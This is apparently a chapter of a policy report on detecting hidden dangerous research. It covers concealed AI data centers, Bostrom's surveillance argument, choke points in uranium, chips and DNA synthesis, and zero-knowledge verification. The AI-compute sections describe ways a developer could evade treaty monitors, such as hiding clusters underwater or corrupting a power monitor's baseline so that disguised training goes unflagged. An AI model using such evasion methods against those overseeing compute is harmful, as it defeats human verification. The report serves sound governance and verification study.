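A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and removing it with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take about three tonnes of water per second. An enrichment plant like Fordow needs far less power, so it is a poor guide to how easily a country could put a large data center inside a mountain.

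Still, a hardened data center can be cooled. A company in Norway already runs a data center in an old mine beside a fjord, which supplies the cooling water. Such a site could be very hard to bomb, but an attacker could still cut its power lines, as Israel did at Natanz. Scher and Thiergart note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might also power such a site secretly.

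Most data centers today have much less protection. Morin (2026) reports in a personal newsletter that Iranian drones knocked three Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates offline on March 2, 2026, and that the centers were still offline almost two weeks later. One newsletter is thin evidence, but the report is plausible because drones can damage ordinary industrial buildings.

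How hard a data center is to detect depends mainly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | difficult to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | has large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
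| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | fits in a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all those below. But the owners of these sites weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents.

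Seeing a site also doesn't reveal its use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the research group Epoch AI, which maps data centers from satellite images, says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using its computers. A rival might therefore bomb a site that runs an online shop and miss the one that trains the dangerous model.

A developer could also scatter the work over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that even 16 H100s with their cooling draw as much electricity as about 20 American homes, day and night. A small site with its own meter would therefore stand out in utility records. If the owner hid it behind a factory's meter, inspectors might have to visit many factories. But only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide 20,000 H100s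 this way.

This would help a government find private developers who break its rules. It would help much less against a government that hides its own project, because that government controls the utility records. MAIM mainly concerns such governments, so foreign spies would probably have to rely on satellites, stolen documents and defectors, as they did with Biopreparat.

A government might also hide a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a government could power and cool 100,000 H100s underwater, and that satellites would probably not notice the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run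 on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Satellites could see the ships that laid the cables and serviced the machines.

An underwater site would be easy to sabotage if anyone found it. Teague and colleagues point to the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and to experiments in which underwater loudspeakers disrupted hard drives. They think underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

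So concealment is a bigger problem for MAIM than concrete fortifications, and it will probably get worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is the current rate according to Parshall, work that needs 100,000 H100s now would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. A cluster of 3,700 would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

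A small hidden project probably couldn't win a race for AI dominance, because competitors working openly would benefit from the same improvements and have far more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million, or 5 percent, of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. But a government or group that wanted a model to help design a pathogen wouldn't need to be ahead of everyone else.

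## Does finding hidden dangerous research require mass surveillance?

Finding hidden dangerous research requires mass surveillance only if a few people could do the work with widely available equipment. Today, the most worrying projects need something scarce, such as enriched uranium, a warehouse of AI chips or made-to-order DNA. Inspectors can monitor the supply of those things without monitoring the whole population. But technology is making all of them cheaper or easier to obtain.

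### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for mass surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

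Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it was luck that nuclear weapons turned out to be this hard to build.

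Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause a catastrophe even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

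He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.

Bostrom then argues that milder remedies would fail. Secrecy would only delay the danger, because other scientists would rediscover the method. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal, and threats of prison wouldn't deter people who don't care if they are caught. Even halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Reducing the total from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between those two figures, and the chance of that is about 7.5 percent.

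The remaining option is policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. This conclusion is hard to avoid if a black ball like the glass-and-metal bomb exists and there is no defense against it. The case for it is much weaker if the weapon needs rare materials or if vaccines and air filters could stop it.

### The freedom tag

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a name he deliberately made Orwellian. The tag hangs around the neck and has cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. It uploads encrypted video and sound, and software interprets the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in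 places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of what a tag would cost now. Finnveden and colleagues' numbers imply that giving each person a full-time AI guard in the early 2030s would cost at least about twice as much, but spotting suspicious behavior should take much less computing power than imitating a human guard.

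Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, but he doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the objections. He suggests it may be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of some staff.

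Bostrom's reservation is that narrow measures cover only some of the possible dangers. A blogger might work out how to turn last week's journal article into a weapon, which could leave governments hours or days to respond. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says that a solution as extreme as mass surveillance is best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. If Bostrom is right about the timing, waiting until then would be too late, because a reliable worldwide surveillance system would take years to build.

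### How many innocent people would it flag?

Suppose 1,000 people are each running a dangerous project, and a system screens all eight billion people once a year. Suppose it also detects every dangerous project and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about eight million innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being guilty.

Now suppose the dangerous work is possible only in 10,000 specialized facilities. At the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would wrongly flag about ten of them. If ten others were dangerous, about half of the alarms would be correct.

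About 35,000 investigators could clear eight million false alarms a year if each alarm took one investigator a day. But a freedom tag monitors people continuously. If the 0.1 percent rate applied to each day, there would be eight million false alarms every day, and the average person would come under suspicion about once every three years.

In Bostrom's system, an officer reviews the feed before anyone acts. If officers wrongly confirmed only 0.1 percent of the eight million false alarms, 8,000 would remain. This assumes that the software and the officers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely, because an innocent chemistry hobbyist who looks suspicious to the software will probably look suspicious to an officer too.

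What happens to the people flagged also matters. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 1,000 plotters, that would mean 100,000 innocent prisoners. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate 80 times lower than 0.1 percent.

The system can't miss many projects either. If any one of 1,000 projects could kill billions of people, catching 99 percent of them would be a failure, because ten would get through. For a 90 percent chance of catching all 1,000, the system could have no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each one. Meeting both requirements is hard because making a detector more sensitive usually means accepting more false alarms.

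Screening facilities avoids most of these problems, but only if nobody can do the work in a garage.

### What inspectors can watch instead

Whether dangerous research can be hidden in a garage depends on how large, costly and distinctive the project must be. Satellites and neighbors can notice a large site. High costs limit how many groups can try, and investigators can trace the payments. If the equipment has few innocent uses, buying it is evidence. Biopreparat was large and expensive, but not distinctive enough for outsiders to recognize it as a weapons program.

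For each kind of project, inspectors can watch a different choke point, or scarce input.

| Choke point | What inspectors can watch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | uranium, centrifuge parts, enrichment plants | smaller and more efficient plants |
| Large AI training runs | advanced chips, data centers | better algorithms, military exemptions |
| DNA synthesis | orders, customers, synthesizers | unscreened suppliers, older machines, other ways to alter DNA |

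Uranium enrichment is the best of the three, since highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses and is very hard to make. But it has become harder to monitor, because the gaseous diffusion plants of the 1940s used roughly 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same work. A diffusion plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would draw about 1.4 megawatts on average, while an efficient centrifuge plant would draw about 30 kilowatts, as much as a couple of dozen American homes.

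Governments therefore also watch the trade in centrifuge parts. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying thousands of these parts to Libya, which helped expose the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Finding the parts did not require cameras in ordinary homes, but by then Khan's network had been selling nuclear technology for well over a decade.

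Enriching uranium with lasers could weaken this choke point further. Bostrom wants to discourage research into it, because any method that needs less energy or space makes a plant easier to hide. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk.

For AI, the difficulty is deciding which projects to watch. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety measures from developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Buterin had thought the threshold was high enough to spare most open-source developers, but he later called the focus on training cost fragile. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the final training run for its V3 model, far below the threshold, though that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Newer models also do more of their computing when they answer questions.

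Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. If stronger controls are needed, he would apply them to industrial-scale chips, not consumer laptops. That protects ordinary users, but it would not help find small projects.

DNA synthesis is the most important choke point for engineered diseases. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and its chemical relatives an outstanding choke point for governing biotechnology. Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

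American policy has moved partway in that direction. Rules that the White House issued on November 5, 2026 require anyone who takes federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders of 50 or more DNA letters and report any they flag. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

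The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that pay for screening may lose business to those that don't. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries that the many DNA synthesizers already in use escape the rules, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in Science. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

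The rules apply only in the United States, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for access to the American market may lead foreign companies to screen too. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even that would offer little protection if criminals knew which suppliers didn't screen, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep criminals uncertain about this.

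DNA screening can therefore make an attack harder, but it is far less reliable than Bostrom's worst case would require. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that regulators lack the capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

### Who would control the surveillance?

A surveillance system that could stop every hidden laboratory would also protect rulers from opposition better than any system built before it. To catch five people who spend a year preparing a pathogen, it must detect that they are meeting privately, buying supplies and hiding what they do. Officers planning a coup and workers planning an illegal strike behave in much the same way. A government could catch them too just by changing what the software looks for. Encryption wouldn't protect them, because the tag's cameras could record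 what they type and read.

Choke-point controls, such as screening DNA orders, are much harder to turn against dissidents than mass surveillance is. Software that checks orders for smallpox genes can't detect political dissent, and most people never order DNA.

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots survive. One compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on. He thinks the risk might still be worth taking. A careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny if it kept governments from starting a more dangerous one in a panic. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan is particularly worried that fear of a catastrophe could lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian leader could then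 take over.

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious improvements to try. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet seems to have done much less harm. But Apple has no prisons and has to obey courts, so its record is weak evidence of how a government would use the same information.

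Mass surveillance would also do little to uncover a government's own secret weapons work, because the government would run the system and could exempt its laboratories. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, which helped keep Biopreparat secret because scientists who wanted to talk had to fear the KGB. For states, Bostrom proposes global governance with inspections as intrusive as necessary. He acknowledges that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end.

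### Whistleblowers

Insiders can expose a secret program without anyone watching the public. Bostrom mentions better systems for whistleblowers among his narrower measures. Such systems work best against large projects, which have more people who might talk.

Biopreparat employed 30,000 people at its peak and stayed secret for sixteen years, so it produced one decisive defector, Pasechnik, in at most 480,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a five-person team would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a defector in a year. The comparison is crude, because many Biopreparat employees didn't know the full purpose of their work, and all of them had reason to fear punishment. Legal protection, rewards and offers of asylum could raise the rate a lot. But even if they raised it a hundredfold, the team would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being exposed by a defector in a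 year.

Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large government programs, where mass surveillance is weakest. But the governments that run these programs are the least likely to protect them. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

Good information also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In July 1994, people living near a compound of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had tried to make biological weapons, complained of a foul smell. Police later found traces of a by-product of the nerve agent sarin in soil at the site. They still hadn't raided the compound by March 1995, when members of the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The police already had a strong lead, though more cameras might have helped.

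Informants can lie, too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials used his story to argue for the war. The laboratories didn't exist, and he later admitted he had made them up. Without a way to check such claims, a system that encourages informants could lead to a war over a weapons program that doesn't exist.

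### Should everyone be able to watch everyone?

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks citizens should respond to surveillance by watching the powerful in return. *In Defense of a Transparent Society* compares this to a restaurant, where diners rarely spy on one another because others would catch them staring. If the restaurant put paper screens between the tables, snoops could listen unseen, and people would have less privacy. Brin expects rules against government surveillance to fail, and challenges readers to name a time when elites let others stop them from watching.

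The secret ballot is a good answer to his challenge. Democratic governments have given up the ability to see how each citizen votes and have mostly kept to that limit, even though the information would be very valuable to them.

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that information is more useful to people who already have power. A police officer who demands your identification can look you up in databases or put you on a watch list, but seeing the officer's identification gives you no comparable power. Brin replies that citizens can offset this by joining organizations and by setting powerful groups against one another, such as regulators against corporations.

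Brin and Schneier agree that citizens should be able to record the police. Schneier describes a New York case in which a teenage suspect secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned the suspect, and prosecutors charged the detective with perjury. But the recording was effective because a court was willing to act on it. Brin's method depends on such institutions, which a tyranny controls or abolishes.

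It also fits dangerous research badly. Diners can see one another because they share a room, but outsiders can't see into a hidden laboratory. If everyone could look inside every laboratory, they might also learn how to make the weapon.

### Opening laboratories instead of homes

Schneier's alternative is to demand openness from those with power. He argues that forcing governments to be open narrows the gap between rulers and ruled, while forcing it on ordinary people widens the gap. For dangerous research, this would mean that states and laboratories disclose their facilities, funding and risky experiments, while citizens keep their privacy.

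A US policy from July 2026 takes a step in this direction. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. Such reporting could catch careless work at known laboratories. A secret laboratory won't report itself, but it may be easier to notice if every legitimate laboratory with similar equipment is publicly listed.

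States can also file false reports. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been expected to declare certain laboratories and biological defense work every year. Many have filed nothing, and the Soviet Union filed declarations while Biopreparat was developing weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have let inspectors check such declarations through visits. It argued that inspectors might expose defense and company secrets and still fail to catch cheaters.

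## Can inspectors verify compliance without learning secrets?

Inspectors can sometimes confirm an agreed fact without learning the secrets behind it. Researchers have done this in the laboratory with stand-ins for nuclear warheads, and a free screening system does the same for DNA orders. These methods therefore address about half of the American objection of 2001 to laboratory inspections. They protect secrets fairly well, but they can't find undeclared sites or make a government admit inspectors.

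It is reasonable to worry that inspections could reveal secrets. In 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its nuclear weapons. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) describes the publications that followed as probably the most precise public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built.

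### What structured transparency means

Structured transparency lets someone learn an agreed fact from private information and nothing more. Secret ballots, which are older than the term, let the public learn who won without revealing how any individual voted. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into five parts.

| Part | What it guarantees | Plain example |
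|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | people who handle the information can't read it | a mail carrier delivers a sealed letter |
| Output privacy | nobody can work backward from the result to other private facts | a company publishes average pay for 1,000 employees, but not for two, who could each work out the other's salary |
| Input verification | the information comes from the right source | a signature shows who approved a document |
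| Output verification | whoever processed the information did it correctly | rival parties watch officials count the votes |
| Flow governance | nobody can change the rules alone | a safe-deposit box opens only with two people's keys |

Privacy and verification usually conflict. A bartender needs to know only that a customer is old enough, but a driver's license also shows a name and address, and no bartender would accept a birth date cut out of the card. Weapons inspectors have the same problem because the details that would convince them are often the ones their host wants to hide. Letting a trusted official see everything doesn't solve it, because somebody then has to watch the official. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can often prove the one necessary fact without revealing the rest.

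### A test for nuclear warheads

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easy to see, rather than individual warheads. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. A future treaty might require countries to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would then need to know that each warhead is real and not a dummy.

An older solution is an information barrier, a sealed machine that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. The host may fear that the machine secretly records the design, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. Neither side can easily check the machine, because modern chips have millions of parts too small to see in X-ray images.

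Inspectors could also test for a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But the host would then know which kinds of cheating would go undetected, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They prefer to compare each object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In their illustration, Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If every pair matches, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the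 last pair, and Bob checks that the two buckets hold the same total. He can't tell how many marbles came from the bags because he never saw how many were in the buckets before she added them. If Alice had prepared one dishonest pair, he would have missed it one time in ten.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers replaced the marbles with neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead and hits detectors on the other side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would form a shadow picture of the design. To prevent this, the host privately preloads each detector with enough counts to even out the totals.

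Suppose the two sides agree on a target of 5,000 counts. Behind one part of a genuine warhead, a detector would register 3,000 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 2,000. Behind a thinner part, a detector would register 4,200, so the host preloads it with 800. Both end at about 5,000. The inspectors see a uniform image, the same one that detectors without a preload would record with nothing blocking the beam.

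Suppose a fake lets through only 2,700 neutrons where the real warhead lets through 3,000. The detector then ends at 4,700 instead of 5,000. Counts like these vary randomly by about the square root of the total, here 71, so the shortfall of 300 is about four standard deviations. A genuine warhead would fall that far short at a given detector only about once in 90,000 measurements.

The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host preloaded exactly 2,000 counts every time, only the 3,000 from the warhead would vary, by about 55. After enough repetitions, an inspector could infer the 3,000 from the 55. The host therefore preloads the detectors with neutrons too, so the preload varies and the total always varies by about 71.

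A dishonest host could preload 2,300 counts for the fake to bring its total to 5,000. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the object being tested. If the dishonest set is used with the reference warhead, it reads 5,300, while the honest set reads 4,700 for the fake. The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspectors' confidence after five rounds as 95 percent. Getting caught also reveals some information about the real warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

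The reference warhead must be real, because if it were a dummy, identical dummies would pass every test. Inspectors could take it from a missile they choose at random among those on duty, since a country is unlikely to put dummies on its working missiles.

### What the experiments found

The 2014 results came from computer simulations, in which the method could detect the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 percent of the total. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a later test with real neutrons, which used two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel instead of a warhead. The seven detectors were tubes of gel full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics for anyone to tamper with.

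The genuine arrangement of cubes passed. A mirror-image arrangement, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing all failed by wide margins. The result was weaker for a fake with one aluminum cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would look at least that different by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, which is too often for a treaty on nuclear weapons. But the target was only about 1,200 bubbles. Raising it to 5,000 would roughly double the number of standard deviations separating this fake from a genuine object.

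Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds with more objects. With ten objects, nine of them fake, the host escapes detection if the inspectors happen to give the one honest set of detectors to the reference warhead, a one in ten chance. If the statistical test also misses 10 percent of mismatches, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round rises to 19 percent.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed a different way to hide the design. The host puts a foil of secret composition in the path of the radiation, so the inspectors measure the warhead and the foil together and can't separate their effects. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek et al., 2017) reports an experiment that used gamma rays to tell stand-ins for genuine warheads from fakes. *A physically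 cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a similar experiment with neutrons.

The most advanced test, reported in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), used real highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, so the researchers counted neutrons at one of those energies and at another where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs strongly, then divided the first count by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

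Their counting machine has no software or digital chips. It has about 500 parts, each around a centimeter in size, which both sides could X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. To guard against doctored machines, the inspectors could supply ten copies and let the host destroy and examine eight. If the inspectors had doctored two of the ten, the chance that both would escape examination would be 1 in 45.

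This is good evidence that the method can catch the wrong material, but the uranium was a foil 0.7 millimeters thick, shaped nothing like a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues did not test plutonium, or fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. Their neutron source was also unsteady. Count rates varied by more than 15 percent within a single day, and the main result comes from the two days without that problem.

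Too many measurements could also give the design away. Fichtlscherer and colleagues studied the MIT idea of measuring only the total radiation that gets through from a given direction. One such measurement reveals almost nothing about the shape, but they showed how to reconstruct simple symmetrical objects from a set of them, even with some noise. They didn't model the secret foil, which would make a real inspection better protected, but a treaty should still limit how many measurements inspectors can take.

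According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another.

### How to screen DNA without reading it

DNA orders, one of the choke points for engineered diseases, are also secret. A customer's sequence may be worth a lot to competitors. The list of sequences that companies should refuse is sensitive too, because it would show an attacker what to make and how to avoid detection. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, which hides both. It works as follows:

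1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into every overlapping stretch of 30 letters. A gene of 1,000 letters has 971 of them. The software also checks some longer stretches and the proteins that the DNA could encode.
2. It converts each stretch into a number and disguises it with a random number that only the company has.
3. It sends the disguised numbers to several key servers, computers that each hold part of a secret key. The servers apply the key without being able to tell what the stretches were.
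4. The company's software removes its random number, which leaves a code that depends only on the stretch and the key.
5. It sends the codes to a database of dangerous sequences, which the system has encoded with the same key. The operator of the database looks for matches but can't read either set of codes.
6. The company receives an answer, such as "accepted" or "denied", and a signed and dated receipt for the screening.

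Ordinary multiplication roughly shows how the disguise works. If a stretch is the number 7 and the company picks 5 at random, it sends their product, 35. The servers, which receive only the 35, multiply it by their key, 3, and return 105. The company divides by 5 and gets 21, which is 7 × 3. In this toy version, the company could find the key by dividing 21 by 7, so the real system uses an operation that is practically impossible to reverse.

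If the encoding used no key, anyone who obtained the codes could encode every known virus and see which ones matched. The servers that hold the key can prevent this by limiting how many requests they answer. Splitting the key among them also prevents any single operator from misusing it. In one version, any three of five servers can use the key together, and the system regularly changes their shares of it, so a thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

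Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. Over 99 percent of the sequences passed, and the system would have denied about 0.4 percent. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so Baum and colleagues count none of the denials as false alarms. Some of these orders presumably came from laboratories with good reasons to study hazardous viruses, and those laboratories would need exemption certificates. The test did not measure how often a skilled attacker could get a disguised sequence through.

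Cost is not a serious obstacle. The software can run on a $50 computer inside a benchtop synthesizer, and Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of central equipment could screen the world's orders for five years. The code is public, so outsiders can look for flaws, as *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) did.

SecureDNA's main weakness is that it relies on the company wanting to avoid making anything dangerous. A company can skip the screening unless its machine won't run without it. The system therefore lets an honest company catch a dishonest customer, but it doesn't stop a government that has its own synthesizer and a secret weapons program.

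### Checking what AI chips are doing

AI is harder to inspect than uranium because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. An agreement might let the owner of a data center use it to answer customers' questions but not to train a more powerful model. The owner would not want inspectors to see its models, training data or customers' messages.

One proposal is for inspectors to repeat parts of a model's training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and a record of the data used since the last one. Inspectors pick a segment, repeat the training from one snapshot and check that they arrive at the next. This still needs research and development, according to the paper. To keep the model private, the inspectors could run the check in a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner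 can't read. Baker and colleagues think that such "confidential computing" may be very useful for treaties (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

But this requires both sides to trust the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. The paper proposes monitoring the cables instead.

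In this design, all data entering or leaving the data center passes through a device that computes a short code, or hash, for each piece. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result. The owner can't substitute other data, because it would have a different hash. Simple optical splitters in the cable let the owner see everything the inspectors receive, so the owner doesn't have to trust the inspectors' equipment.

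Inspectors would not need to check many records. If 0.1 percent are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. But the owner might hide a message in the timing of the data or in unused parts of its labels, so the device also has to scramble those. The device is meant to stop the owner from sending the results of secret training out over the monitored cables. It doesn't prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

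Inspectors could also monitor a chip's electricity use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He first recorded the chip doing permitted work, which meant idling or answering questions, and the monitor then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among the permitted work, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

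At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But the rate is based on a single false alarm, which is too few to estimate it well. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the monitor against an owner who keeps adjusting the disguise to fool it.

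More seriously, the owner could spoil the first recording. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the roughly half hour of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one kind of disguised training, with no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

The chips could also be designed to begin a large training run only after every required party has approved it with a digital signature. This idea is related to Buterin's proposal for a hardware pause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that no prototype exists and that nobody has settled what should happen if one of those parties doesn't respond.

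| Method | What inspectors see | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring electricity | the current drawn by each chip | a test on one chip |
| Monitoring cables | hashes of all traffic, and whether sampled data matches them | a detailed design |
| Replaying training | whether sampled segments give the recorded result | needs more research |
| Joint approval | requests to start a run | no prototype |

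### Sites that nobody has declared

Suppose a country declares 500 warheads and hides another 50. All 500 could pass the neutron test, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the hidden 50. Glaser and Goldston distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, and their method addresses only correctness. Cankaya and colleagues likewise leave undeclared computers out of their design.

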